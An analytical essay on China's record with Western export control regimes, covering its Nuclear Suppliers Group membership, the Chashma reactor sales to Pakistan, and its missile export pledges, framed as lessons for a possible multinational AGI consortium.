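# China and the Western export control clubs: why it joined some, stayed outside others, and what that implies for an AGI consortium

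## Export control clubs and China's place in them

An export control club is an informal group of supplier states that agree on which sensitive goods and technologies to control and on guidelines for exporting them. Officials more often call it an export control regime. The four main clubs are the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Australia Group (chemical and biological weapons), the Missile Technology Control Regime, and the Wassenaar Arrangement (conventional arms and civilian technology with military uses). Western governments took the lead in creating them, although the Soviet Union belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group from the start and Russia helped to found Wassenaar.

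China's government has long objected that these clubs are discriminatory because a self-selected group of suppliers writes rules that also affect countries outside the group. Yet China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004, applied to the missile regime the same year, and held several rounds of talks with the other two clubs. It has never founded a rival to any of them.

If the United States and its allies ever set out together to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, they would have to decide whether to include China. China's experience inside some export control clubs and outside others is relevant to that decision, even though those clubs withhold goods and an AGI project would build something.

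### How a club works

None of the clubs is based on a treaty, so the Nuclear Suppliers Group uses the term "participating governments" rather than "members". Participants follow much the same routine in each club.

Members of an export control club start by agreeing on a control list, a published list of items that each of them will license before export. Some entries cover goods made specially for weapons or nuclear plants. Others cover dual-use items, goods or technologies with both civilian and military uses, such as precision machine tools. Until 1992, the nuclear suppliers listed only specialised nuclear material and equipment. They added a dual-use list after learning that Iraq, which had promised under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) not to seek nuclear weapons, had been buying unlisted dual-use goods to make the listed equipment itself. Before adding a dual-use item, the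 suppliers consider whether proliferators have sought it, whether governments can control it, and whether controlling it would help.

The guidelines that accompany the list tell governments how to judge an application. The Missile Technology Control Regime's guidelines sort items by danger. Category I covers rockets and drones that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, and their main subsystems. Governments start from a strong presumption against exporting these, whatever the buyer's purpose, and may never export the factories that make them. Category II covers less sensitive parts and dual-use goods, which governments license case by case.

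Each government then writes the list and guidelines into its own law, which gives them legal force. An exporter applies to its own government for a licence, and that government decides alone. The Nuclear Suppliers Group does not make collective decisions on licences, and the missile regime has no mechanism for checking whether its partners comply. Both clubs also expect governments to have "catch-all" controls, which let them require a licence for an unlisted item when they suspect it will be used for weapons.

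Members of these clubs tell each other when they refuse an export licence. Otherwise a buyer turned away in one country could try the next, and the more careful seller would lose the business. Missile regime partners follow a "no-undercut" policy, which requires them to consult the government that refused an export before they export the same item. The Wassenaar Arrangement is looser. Its participants report transfers and denials of certain dual-use goods to outside destinations every six months, but according to its *About Us* page, each keeps sole responsibility for its decisions.

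All four clubs decide by consensus, so any member can block a new listing or a new member. By 2024 Wassenaar's participants had failed to agree on controls for quantum computing, and governments were acting on their own, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Wassenaar Arrangement* page. Italy vetoed India's application to the missile regime in October 2015, then allowed India to join the following June after the two countries struck a deal, according to the Initiative's *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)* page.

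Applicants must also meet entry criteria, which some clubs word more strictly than others. The Australia Group's *Membership* page requires a candidate to belong to the treaties banning chemical and biological weapons, to make, export or tranship controlled items, and to enforce controls on all items on the group's lists, and it allows no exemptions. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Participants* page lists comparable criteria, including an effective national control system and good standing under the NPT or an equivalent agreement, but calls them "factors taken into account", which leaves existing participants more room for political judgement.

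Admission does not entitle a state to other members' technology. The missile regime's partners have explicitly affirmed that none of them has a right to obtain technology from another or a duty to supply it. A new partner does gain a vote on the rules and access to shared information about refused licences and suspicious shipments.

### The clubs and their members

The oldest export control club still active is the Zangger Committee, which dates from 1971 and interprets one clause of the NPT. Article III.2 requires international inspections, known as safeguards, when parties supply nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process it, to states without nuclear weapons. The treaty does not specify which equipment this covers, so the committee drew up a list. By August 1974 its members had agreed on the basic rules in two memoranda, one for material and one for equipment, according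 to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), an American research centre. They also agreed that the committee's decisions would not be legally binding.

In the same year, India exploded a nuclear device, which showed that a buyer could misuse technology supplied for peaceful purposes. The main suppliers, including some outside the NPT, began meeting in London and formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 1975. They adopted the Zangger list and added conditions, such as physical protection for nuclear material and special caution in exporting plants that enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel. The group now has 48 participating governments.

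Fifteen states founded the Australia Group in 1985, after United Nations investigators found that the ingredients and equipment for chemical attacks in the Iran–Iraq war had come from several Western countries. The group extended its work to biological weapons in 1991. Its participants are 42 countries and the European Union (Australia Group, 2026). *The Australia Group at 40* (Brockmann, 2025) points out that it is the only one of the four main clubs without Russia.

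The G7 countries set up the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1987 to slow the spread of missiles able to carry nuclear weapons. In 1992 they widened its purpose to cover delivery systems for chemical and biological weapons. It now has 35 partners, including Russia, which joined in 1995.

Unlike the other clubs, the Wassenaar Arrangement succeeded a Cold War embargo body, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). From 1950 CoCom kept militarily useful technology from communist states, and by its end it had 17 Western-aligned members. They dissolved it in March 1994 because an East–West embargo no longer made sense after the Cold War. In 1996, 33 states, including Russia, launched Wassenaar to prevent "destabilising accumulations" of conventional arms and dual-use technology. It has 42 participants and describes itself as not directed against any state. Its dual-use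 list includes electronics, computers, telecommunications, lasers and aerospace, so it affects much more ordinary high-technology trade than the other clubs' lists do.

### China's status

China set out its position club by club in a December 2021 government white paper, reproduced in China Daily's *China's Export Controls* (2021). The clubs' published rosters confirm who is a member. The date for the Zangger Committee comes from an earlier white paper carried by China Daily (2005), and the dates of the Wassenaar talks come from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

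| Club | Field | China's status | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zangger Committee (1971) | Nuclear exports under the NPT | Member | Joined October 1997 |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group (1975) | Nuclear and related dual-use items | Member | Joined 2004 |
| Australia Group (1985) | Chemical and biological items | Dialogue partner; application disputed | Six rounds of consultations by 2021 |
| Missile Technology Control Regime (1987) | Missiles, drones and their parts | Applicant | Applied 2004, never admitted |
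| Wassenaar Arrangement (1996) | Conventional arms and dual-use technology | Dialogue partner; application disputed | Five rounds of dialogue, 2004–2008 |

The word "disputed" reflects a conflict between sources. Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta of SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, wrote in June 2026 that China had applied to the Australia Group, Wassenaar and the missile regime in the 2000s. Chinese official accounts mention only one application. *China and Multilateral Export Control Mechanisms* (2010), by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, says that China had "formally applied" to the missile regime and kept up "contact and exchanges" with the other two. A review of 2004 by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies also found one application and two sets of consultations. These accounts were written closer to the events and agree with one another,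 so "dialogue partner" is the safer description.

China now says less even about its application to join the missile regime. It still listed the application in 2021, but the passage on the clubs in its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' November 2025 arms control white paper mentions only "contacts" with the regime.

China has therefore fully joined one of the four main clubs, or two of five counting the Zangger Committee. This record is mixed: China neither joined the whole system nor was shut out of it by the West. The clubs have also admitted other countries outside the Western alliance. Russia belongs to three of the four. India, whose 1974 nuclear explosion prompted the creation of the first, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, now belongs to the missile regime, Wassenaar and the Australia Group but not to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which is the reverse of China's position.

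### Four ways to respond to a club

A state can respond to a club that others have founded by joining it, following its rules from outside, retaliating with national measures, or founding a rival. People arguing about China often treat evidence for one of these responses as evidence for another, although the responses have different requirements and drawbacks.

A state needs the consent of every existing member to join a club. It can instead adhere without anyone's consent, by undertaking to follow the club's guidelines and lists as a non-member. A government that wants to adhere to the nuclear guidelines writes to the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that runs nuclear inspections. The Australia Group has accepted similar notices since 2014, though Kazakhstan was the only state to send one until Albania and Montenegro did so in 2025.

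China has taken on much of what adherence to the Missile Technology Control Regime involves, without the formal status. In November 2000 it promised not to help other states acquire missiles that could deliver a nuclear warhead, which it defined by the regime's own threshold of a 500-kilogram payload and a 300-kilometre range. In August 2002 it published a list of missile-related goods that needed government approval for export, according to the Arms Control Association, an American non-profit. China is not among the four formal adherents listed on the regime's *Membership* page (Cyprus, Estonia, Kazakhstan and Latvia). But the Nuclear Threat Initiative records that China has agreed to apply the regime's guidelines.

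A country can retaliate with export controls on its own, without partners or an agreed list. According to SIPRI, China has controlled exports of critical minerals and the technology for processing them since 2023, first in response to American technology restrictions and later to American tariffs. Club membership does not prevent such measures. China was a member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group when it imposed its controls, and the United States, a founder of all four clubs, has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2018, often going beyond what the clubs had agreed.

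China has not created a rival club, which would need its own members and an agreed policy on what to supply or withhold. The closest it has come is a campaign at the UN General Assembly, which adopted Chinese-sponsored resolutions on "peaceful uses" of technology in 2021, 2022 and 2024. These call for an end to undue restrictions on developing countries. Many governments read them as an attack on the clubs, Brockmann reports, and all 42 states in the Australia Group voted against them or abstained. The resolutions challenge the clubs' legitimacy but do not create a body to coordinate exports in their place.

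These distinctions limit what any one episode can prove. China's mineral controls are evidence that a state outside most of the clubs can retaliate forcefully, but not that it will organise other suppliers against the clubs. China's 2002 missile list shows that it was willing to write club standards into its law. The list doesn't show how strictly officials enforced those standards or how China would have used a vote inside the regime.

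Governments and analysts have drawn four different conclusions from this history. One is that the clubs should admit China once it meets their standards, because rules that exclude a major supplier leave a large gap. John Wolf, then the US assistant secretary of state for nonproliferation, defended American support for Chinese membership before Congress in *China in the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG)* (Wolf 2004). A second is that China should adhere to the rules without joining, which would cover its exports without giving Beijing a veto. A third is that the clubs should keep China out until its conduct matches its promises. American and British officials interviewed by the Arms Control Association said that missile regime members gave doubts about whether it did as their reason for not taking up China's bid in 2005. Beijing itself blames the clubs, and argues that rules on sensitive technology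 should come from universal agreements in which developing countries have a say.

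## The case for admitting China, made for the Nuclear Suppliers Group

People who favour admitting China argue that a club should stay open to admitting a rival supplier, offer it something in return for better conduct, and be patient. The US government took this approach to China's application to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and John Wolf defended it before a House committee on 18 May 2004, nine days before the group met to decide. China has now been a member for 22 years, long enough to compare its conduct with what Wolf predicted.

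### From the 1985 agreement to the Zangger Committee

In July 1985, American and Chinese negotiators initialled an agreement on peaceful nuclear cooperation that would let American companies sell nuclear technology to China. It took effect that December, but for years nobody could export under it because Congress first required the president to certify China's conduct on proliferation and then wait 30 days in session, according to the Congressional Research Service (2005). No president made the certification for more than a decade, and Wolf told the committee that the reasons were classified. After the Tiananmen crackdown of 1989, Congress suspended nuclear cooperation altogether and demanded a further certification.

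One of the main American worries was Pakistan. Records described by the National Security Archive (2004), a research group that publishes declassified documents, show that officials were concerned in 1989 about reports that China was helping Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme. Chinese diplomats denied the reports. In 1992 the United States pressed China to make full-scope safeguards a condition of the power reactor it was selling to Pakistan. Full-scope safeguards are international inspections of all of a country's nuclear activities. Pakistan, which has never joined the NPT, does not accept them. China supplied the reactor anyway, at Chashma, with inspections of that plant alone.

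By 1994 the Clinton administration thought that China was beginning to take proliferation more seriously. It suggested that the 1985 agreement could be implemented if China took certain steps, including joining either the Zangger Committee or the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Negotiations began in the spring of 1995.

China joined the Zangger Committee in October 1997 rather than the Nuclear Suppliers Group, for what Wolf called an "obvious reason". The Nuclear Suppliers Group had required full-scope safeguards as a condition of supply since 1992, so China's trade with Pakistan would have broken the group's rules. The Zangger Committee's rules call for inspections of only the supplied items, so China could join and keep selling to Pakistan.

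At about the same time, China also issued nuclear export controls whose lists matched the Nuclear Suppliers Group's, and at a summit with the United States in October 1997 it promised not to assist nuclear plants that were closed to inspectors. It also agreed to stop nuclear cooperation with Iran, except for two existing projects. The Clinton administration then made its certification, which the National Security Archive dates to 1997.

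This is good evidence for using inducements. The United States offered a benefit with conditions, and China met most of them. But China could choose between two clubs, and it joined the one whose rules let it keep supplying its most controversial customer.

### The road to full membership

After 1997 the Nuclear Suppliers Group included China in its yearly outreach to non-members. Wolf, who chaired the group in the spring of 2002, recalled that Chinese officials had by then shown informal interest in joining. They had also asked how the group treated contracts that a new member had already signed. The group grandfathers such contracts, so a new member can complete them even if the group's rules would otherwise forbid them. Wolf took the question as a clear signal that China was thinking about membership.

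At their 2003 plenary in Busan, South Korea, the members agreed by consensus to pursue China's membership over the following year. That autumn, Chinese officials in Vienna asked about the grandfather clause again. In September, China also agreed with the United States on a system of written assurances that neither government would pass the other's nuclear technology to a third country without consent.

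China applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group on 26 January 2004. It promised to follow the group's guidelines and lists once admitted, and said it would amend its law to make full-scope safeguards a condition of its nuclear exports. If the amendment was late, China would issue a decree to the same effect. In March the group's chair concluded that China had done everything necessary for the members to consider its application.

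By the day before Wolf's testimony, nine governments had replied in favour, including the United States and Russia. Another 21, all in the European Union, wanted to discuss China's application at the plenary. This was mainly because Russia was reluctant to admit Estonia and Lithuania, which had also applied, and the EU governments wanted to consider all the pending applications together.

The 40 members approved China, Estonia, Lithuania and Malta at their meeting in Gothenburg, Sweden, on 27 and 28 May. The four became full members on 10 June, after an exchange of letters, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Suppliers Pass on U.S. Proposals*. American negotiators had first suggested that China join nine years earlier. Waiting also let China choose when to join, and it became a member five weeks after agreeing to supply Pakistan with a second reactor.

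### What each side stood to gain

Wolf mainly argued that China, as a significant nuclear supplier, should follow the same rules as other suppliers. Until then the United States had mostly pressed China on its own, but inside the group several dozen other governments could do so too. Chinese officials would also regularly hear those governments' views on proliferation, which Wolf said "can only help." Sean Lucas, in *China Enters the Nuclear Suppliers Group*, also welcomed the decision, because all five nuclear weapon states recognised by the NPT could now coordinate their export policies within one group.

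China's own reasons for joining were less clear. At the House International Relations Committee hearing *Should China Join the Nuclear Suppliers Group?* (2004), Gary Ackerman, a Democrat from New York, asked what Beijing would get out of joining. Wolf offered an answer, then said that he could not speak for China. He thought that membership suited the standing China sought as a permanent member of the UN Security Council, and that it would help China keep cooperating with other members on civil nuclear power. Above all, China would help set the rules of the nuclear trade. Chinese officials spoke only of the common good. In China Daily's *China joins Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2004), Zhang Huazhu, a vice minister at the commission in charge of defence industry, said that China's entry contributed "tremendously" to non-proliferation.

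Both governments also had commercial interests. The Washington Times (2004) reported that Chinese leaders had told the US energy secretary they would build 50 to 60 reactors over the next 16 years. Wolf denied that the hope of sales had influenced the decision on membership, although he said the administration wanted American companies to sell reactors to China. In February 2005 the American company Westinghouse bid to supply four reactors, with the administration's support. The bid suggests that neither government wanted a quarrel over nuclear matters in 2004, but it does not refute Wolf, since the 1985 agreement was the legal basis for such sales whether or not China belonged to the group.

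The United States also told China that, in return, it expected support for two proposals by President Bush. One would stop the spread of technology for enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel. The other would allow nuclear exports only to countries that had accepted an additional protocol, which gives international inspectors wider access. The Gothenburg meeting adopted neither. Several members thought the first would deny countries their right to peaceful technology, and Argentina, Brazil and Russia had reservations about the second. China did not yet have a vote, so the outcome doesn't show whether it would have kept its side of such a bargain.

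### Why Wolf kept missiles and chemicals out of it

Wolf acknowledged to the committee that Chinese companies were still selling missile and chemical goods, especially to Iran. The United States had sanctioned some of them as recently as April 2004. He said China had written good export control laws in 2002, but that companies did not yet believe the government would enforce them. He thought China had done better on nuclear goods.

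Wolf opposed withholding membership until China improved in all areas, because the two governments had been negotiating about nuclear conduct for a decade, with nuclear goals and a nuclear reward. He argued that adding other conditions "at the last moment" would win nothing on missiles or chemicals and would end the nuclear cooperation already under way. Ackerman proposed a narrower trade, in which China would press Pakistan to tighten its export controls. Wolf answered that Ackerman overestimated the leverage membership gave the United States.

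This argument makes sense, because an applicant has little reason to meet a club's conditions if it expects members to add new ones whenever it comes close. In China Daily's *US backs China joining nuclear group* (2004), Evan Medeiros of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, described the US decision to back China as a way to recognise real progress on nuclear issues and to encourage more in "troublesome areas" such as missile exports. He hoped this further progress might come without being made a condition of membership.

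Wolf's reply was weaker on Pakistan, however, because reactor sales to Pakistan were a nuclear matter and conflicted with the group's own central rule. Settling them in detail before admission would not have tied membership to an unrelated issue.

### The opponents in 2004

The Bush administration was divided. The Pentagon and Under Secretary of State John Bolton opposed China's membership because of the Pakistani reactors, according to officials quoted in press reports at the time. One official told Reuters that the State Department had asked China for assurance that inspectors would have access to those reactors but had not received a satisfactory answer. The Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report 11 May, 2004* (2004) summarised the story. A week later Wolf told Congress that the second Chashma reactor would be under international safeguards.

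Members of both parties questioned him closely. Henry Hyde, the committee's Republican chairman, called China one of the "principal sinners" in the spread of nuclear technology and asked whether its conversion was sincere. Tom Lantos, the senior Democrat, was willing to treat membership as a test of China's conduct, but he first wanted written details of the Pakistani contract so that China could not later justify further sales as "follow on contracts".

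Ackerman then asked whether Wolf had seen the contract. Wolf had not, and he was not aware that anyone had asked for it. The department had instead requested "full information" about the project, and as far as Wolf knew, China had not replied. Ackerman said that "maybe they are not grandfathered in."

Nick Smith, a Republican from Michigan, asked Wolf three times whether China would be allowed to make such a deal after joining. Wolf kept answering that the existing contract was grandfathered. Smith also pointed out that Russia had belonged to the group for years and still made exports that the United States considered improper. Wolf conceded that members interpreted the rules differently.

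After the decision, the freelance commentator Kaushik Kapisthalam made a harsher criticism in SpaceDaily's *Rewarding China's Proliferation* (2004), calling China's entry a likely "Trojan Horse". China had concluded the reactor deal while investigators were exposing the smuggling network of the Pakistani nuclear scientist A. Q. Khan, which had circulated a Chinese warhead design. Kapisthalam thought that better export laws did not address the problem, because the companies making the worst sales belonged to the state and had ties to its leaders. If so, China's choices about particular sales would be much better evidence of its intentions than its new regulations.

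### Chashma 2 and the limits of grandfathering

The second Chashma reactor, a small plant of about 300 megawatts, does not settle the argument, because the group's rules allowed China to complete deals made before 10 June 2004. Press reports and the Arms Control Association's *Congress Questions U.S. Support for China Joining Nuclear Group* dated this deal to early May 2004, while the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Pakistan* says the parties signed the contract in 2000. The timing looked bad, as Smith said, but China was using an exception that the group offered to every new member.

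The exception was loosely worded, at least as American officials described it. Wolf said it covered "agreements and contracts" from before membership. A contract usually names a particular plant, but a cooperation agreement can cover decades of trade that nobody has yet planned. If such an agreement is enough to exempt a sale, the exemption may never expire.

China seems to have accepted the narrower reading when it joined. In *Moving Forward on China, Pakistan, and the NSG* (2011), the nuclear trade expert Mark Hibbs of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, reported that Beijing told the group in 2004 that it did not intend to sell Pakistan any power reactors beyond the first two at Chashma. Beijing also listed the goods it had already committed to supply. Hibbs's account relied on participants' memories of a closed meeting, but The Hindu, an Indian newspaper that did not oppose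 the later sales, also reported that other members cited a 2004 declaration limiting the exemption to equipment and fuel for those two reactors.

### The reactors that came later

In early 2010 Hibbs visited a nuclear industry exhibition in Beijing, where a subsidiary of the state-owned China National Nuclear Corporation displayed a list of its construction projects through 2015. The list included two new reactors at Chashma. Until then there had been only rumours and unconfirmed statements from Pakistani officials about them.

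China maintained that these reactors, Chashma 3 and 4, were grandfathered too. A foreign ministry spokesperson said a 2003 agreement with Pakistan covered them, according to an analysis by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). A column in The Express Tribune, a Pakistani newspaper, traced China's right to supply them to a 30-year cooperation agreement of September 1986 and later agreements. The column added that every Pakistani power reactor, including those still planned, would be open to inspectors.

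Inspecting a power plant makes it harder to divert its fuel to weapons, but the group's rule calls for inspections of all of a buyer's nuclear facilities. The rule is meant to stop a buyer from running a weapons programme elsewhere while getting foreign help with its electricity, as Pakistan was doing. An American official, quoted in the Washington Free Beacon's *China's Nuke Sales a Go*, said that the new reactors went beyond the cooperation exempted in 2004.

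If Hibbs's account of the 2004 meeting is right, the official's reading is more convincing. China had strong reason then to mention any broader entitlement under the 2003 agreement, but instead told the group that it planned no further sales.

Members raised the matter at their 2010 plenary in Christchurch, New Zealand, where several governments, including the United States, asked China to explain its intentions. Chinese officials replied vaguely that all of China's exports would follow the guidelines. Hibbs reported that the other 45 members had no common response, and the State Department avoided taking a strong public position afterwards, according to Global Issues' *White House Low-Key on China-Pakistan Nuke Deal* (2010). That September, China indicated that it might see no need for the group's approval. The next day, a senior American official suggested that the group should address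 the plans, according to The Express Tribune's *Atomic body should address China-Pakistan deal* (2010).

China could have asked the group for an exemption, but a 2013 commentary from the American Foreign Policy Council, a Washington think tank, noted that members might well have refused one for a country as unstable as Pakistan. Going ahead after a refusal would have been an open breach. By insisting that it needed no exemption, China kept a legal argument, though a weak one, and avoided a vote.

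The United States had made objecting harder. In 2008 it persuaded the group to exempt India, which also has nuclear weapons and does not accept full-scope safeguards. China accepted the exemption but let members know it favoured equal treatment, and Pakistan has demanded the same rights ever since. The procedure differed in an important way, since the United States won the consent of every member and China did not seek it. Still, the India exemption showed that full-scope safeguards were negotiable for a favoured partner. It is therefore hard to know whether China would have stopped at two reactors if the group had refused to exempt India. In 2011 Hibbs and two Carnegie colleagues, Toby Dalton and George Perkovich, proposed that the group set criteria under which any country without full-scope safeguards could qualify for civil nuclear trade. They wanted to give China and Pakistan a reason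 to bring their trade back within the group's procedures.

China's nuclear trade with Pakistan grew instead. Chashma 4 began supplying electricity in June 2017. China then moved from small reactors to its large Hualong One design, whose first two exports went to Karachi. The first, Karachi 2, was connected to the grid in March 2021. By late 2013, according to Hibbs (2013), China was already citing an agreement that predated its membership to defend its continuing exports to Pakistan, so its defense no longer depended on any particular reactor.

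A fifth reactor at Chashma is now under construction. China and Pakistan signed a $4.8 billion deal for it in June 2023, 19 years after China joined the group. *China Constructs Nuclear Reactor in Pakistan* (Huang, 2023) reports Beijing's long-standing position that its exports to Pakistan are grandfathered. Workers poured the first concrete in December 2024, and in March 2026 the International Atomic Energy Agency's board unanimously approved an inspection agreement for the plant, according to *IAEA approves Chashma safeguards deal* (The Express Tribune, 2026). That vote concerned inspections and did not endorse the sale under the group's rules.

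On 10 November 2026, Pakistan's prime minister attended a ceremony as builders lifted the inner dome of the Chashma 5 reactor into place. The reactor should start generating power in September 2030, according to World Nuclear News' *Dome installed at Pakistan's Chashma unit 5* (2026). Pakistan already has six working power reactors, which generate about 17% of its electricity. China supplied all six, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Pakistan*. Chashma 5 is China's seventh reactor for Pakistan, and five of the seven were not among the two that China reportedly named in 2004.

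### How Wolf's predictions fared

Wolf was wrong about Pakistan. He had told Congress that Russia caused difficulties in the group because it wanted to protect its nuclear customers, and that this was "not an issue for China". His evidence was China's cooperative record in the Zangger Committee. But that committee's rules had never conflicted with the Pakistan trade, so seven years of cooperation there could not show how China would act when a rule required it to give up a customer. Other members did press China at several plenaries, as Wolf had expected, but it kept selling to Pakistan.

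His case is stronger for the years before China joined. Between 1995 and 2004 China adopted nuclear export controls and, as far as American officials could tell, largely ended its nuclear cooperation with Iran. Later improvements are harder to credit to membership itself. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says China promotes updates to the group's guidelines and lists and supports its outreach to non-members, but this is China's own account of its role.

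Keeping China out would not have stopped the reactor sales to Pakistan either. As a member of only the Zangger Committee, China could have sold Pakistan the same plants, with the same inspections, without breaking any club's rules. Admitting China did, however, damage the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now had a member openly stretching its central condition of supply. Hibbs warned in 2011 that quietly accepting China's claim would further erode the group's credibility.

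The members had the most leverage before 10 June 2004, while they could still keep China out. Lantos wanted to use that leverage to get the scope of the Pakistani contract in writing. If Hibbs's sources are right, China did tell the group what it meant to supply, and the sales went ahead anyway. A more detailed list would have made China's later claim harder to defend, but the group still could not have enforced the list.

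## The case for adherence without membership

China's reactor sales to Pakistan showed that a member can stretch a club's central rule and keep its seat. A country's own export law may therefore matter more than its membership. On this view, a club achieves most of its aims when outsiders adopt its list and guidelines, and it doesn't have to give them a vote.

Richard Boucher, the US State Department's spokesman, took this position in November 2000, after China promised missile export controls much like those of the Missile Technology Control Regime. According to the transcript in Disarmament Diplomacy's *China Missile Export & US Sanctions Announcements* (2000), when a reporter asked why China had not joined, Boucher replied that the regime admits members by consensus and that Washington's concern was for China to control its exports. Chinese controls "largely equivalent" to the regime's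 would achieve that.

### Why outsiders copy the lists

The clubs publish their control lists, so any government can use them. SIPRI describes the lists as de facto international standards. A government starting from scratch would have to decide which machine tools or rocket parts to control and at what level of performance, then get its ministries to agree. The clubs' members have already done this work.

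China took advantage of it in 1997 and 1998. The United States wanted China to adopt controls on dual-use nuclear goods before a summit in October 1997. Wolf told Congress how Dick Stratford, an American negotiator, had pressed for them. The Chinese side said there was no time, because writing a list was complicated and getting the ministries to approve it would be worse. Stratford asked why they would "reinvent the wheel". More than 30 supplier countries had accepted the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list, and the International Atomic Energy Agency had already published it in Chinese. The Chinese negotiators answered that they could not slavishly copy what others had done. The entries in the list China published the following year matched the group's "right down to the indentations."

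Wolf told this story second-hand, to a committee he was trying to persuade. But Yuan (2002), in *Assessing Chinese Nonproliferation Policy*, also found that China's 1997 list of specialised nuclear equipment was identical to the group's. China didn't need any club's consent to adopt such controls. In June 1998 it extended its chemical controls to dual-use chemicals on the Australia Group's list, and that November it issued rules on 183 dual-use technologies, including some on Wassenaar's list.

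China expected something in return, usually from Washington. Its nuclear export rules helped clear the way for implementing the 1985 nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States. For missile export controls, the main inducement was the satellite launch business. Chinese companies charged between $15 million and $30 million per launch, and in the early 1990s most of their customers used American-made satellites, which needed US export licences. These figures come from *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes* (Medeiros 2002), a history of the negotiations that draws on interviews with officials from both countries.

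India made a similar bargain. In July 2005 it promised the United States that it would adhere to the guidelines of both the missile regime and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, although it belonged to neither. In return, President George W. Bush promised to seek civil nuclear trade for India, which led to the group's exemption for India in 2008. India did not join the missile regime until 2016.

American law also rewards adherence. The missile sanctions law of 1990 penalises companies that supply missile technology to a programme in a country "that is not an MTCR adherent". Under the law, adherents are the regime's members and countries that apply its standards under an understanding with the United States. Exports that an adherent's own laws authorise are generally exempt. The regime, not American law, gives members a vote and access to shared information. The exemption did not protect Chinese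 companies, which Washington sanctioned in 1993 and 2001 despite their government's pledges.

### The first missile pledges, 1991 and 1992

China took about a year to copy a nuclear export control list, but more than a decade to turn its promises on missile exports into published law. China and the United States disagreed about what almost every one of those promises meant.

China and the United States disagreed first about the M-11, a mobile, solid-fuelled missile that China had developed for export. China advertised it as carrying 800 kilograms for 290 kilometres, and argued that it fell short of the regime's threshold of 500 kilograms and 300 kilometres. But a missile flies farther with a lighter load. American officials calculated that the M-11 would pass 300 kilometres with a 500-kilogram payload, so they considered it covered.

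In June 1991 the United States imposed sanctions on two Chinese companies for supplying M-11 technology to Pakistan. It also blocked sales of high-performance computers and stopped approving satellite exports to China. Secretary of State James Baker went to Beijing that November, on the first public visit by a senior American official since the Tiananmen crackdown. Baker announced that China intended to observe the regime's "guidelines and parameters", and that the United States understood this to cover the M-11 and the longer-range M-9. The Chinese foreign ministry said only that China "may consider" observing them. The United States asked for the promise in writing, received a letter in February 1992 and lifted the sanctions soon after.

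Baker told Congress that China had specifically agreed to include the M-11. Years later he told Medeiros that the promise clearly covered the M-9 but probably not the M-11. His memoirs say that the Chinese negotiators rejected "will observe" and insisted on "intends to observe".

China cancelled a contract to sell M-9 missiles to Syria, but in November 1992 it delivered 34 M-11s to Pakistan, according to Gordon Oehler, a former head of the CIA's Nonproliferation Center. Two months earlier, the United States had agreed to sell 150 F-16 fighters to Taiwan, which Beijing saw as breaking a 1982 American promise to limit such sales. Medeiros thinks the delivery was probably retaliation. Wolfsthal (1994), in *U.S. and Chinese Views on Proliferation*, also thought China might have supplied Pakistan to pressure Washington over the fighters.

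### The joint statement of October 1994

The Clinton administration imposed new sanctions on ten Chinese entities in August 1993. The State Department concluded that the evidence proved only a transfer of M-11 components, while the CIA believed that Pakistan had received whole missiles. China denied the sale and threatened to reconsider its commitment to the regime. The dispute lasted more than a year, partly because the two governments were also arguing over human rights and trade.

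In an October 1994 joint statement, China promised not to export ground-to-ground missiles "inherently capable" of meeting the regime's range and payload threshold. The term covered any missile that could meet the threshold, whatever its maker advertised. This outright ban was stricter than the regime's own presumption against such exports. In exchange, the United States lifted the sanctions it had imposed in 1993.

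Wolfsthal noticed that Chinese officials still avoided mentioning the M-11 and never admitted that it met the new definition. But according to Medeiros, China stopped exporting complete missiles of this class. This was the most important result of the pledges, because a buyer without its own missile industry needs complete missiles.

Chinese companies turned to selling components, materials and production equipment, mainly to Pakistan and Iran. They helped Pakistan build a factory at Rawalpindi that made a Pakistani version of the M-11. When American officials complained in 1995, Chinese diplomats said for the first time that their promise covered the regime's guidelines and parameters but not its annex. The annex is the control list, so without it the promise hardly restricted the trade in parts. The diplomats also repeated that China had never accepted a 1993 revision of the guidelines,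 which covers missiles of any range if the buyer intends them to carry nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

### The pledge of November 2000

In 1998 the Clinton administration tried to get China to adopt the full list. It offered to support Chinese membership of the regime, allow more satellite launches and waive the Tiananmen sanctions on all future launches. In return, China would have had to introduce effective missile export controls and stop helping missile programmes in Iran, Pakistan and several other countries. China rejected the offer that April.

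In June 1998 China made a narrower promise, to prevent exports that could help India or Pakistan build ballistic missiles able to deliver nuclear weapons. Chinese help for Pakistan's missile programmes increased later that year. When challenged, Chinese officials said they were helping only with missiles like the M-11, which they classed as non-nuclear.

The pledge of 21 November 2000 weakened that argument by defining nuclear-capable missiles by the regime's threshold, which made it harder for China to class the M-11 as non-nuclear. China said it had "no intention" of helping any country, in any way, to develop such missiles, and promised to publish a control list that included dual-use items. The statement did not mention the regime. When asked why China had copied the guidelines without joining, an embassy spokesman said that Beijing saw no "rush" and pointed out that others had drawn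 up the regime without China (Scoblic, 2000, *China Issues Missile Export Pledge; U.S. Says It Will Waive Sanctions*).

Washington waived the sanctions that US law required for past Chinese help to missile programmes in Pakistan and Iran, and imposed sanctions on the Pakistani and Iranian buyers instead. It also resumed processing licences for satellite launches, which it had suspended that February, and agreed to discuss extending a 1995 agreement on commercial launches.

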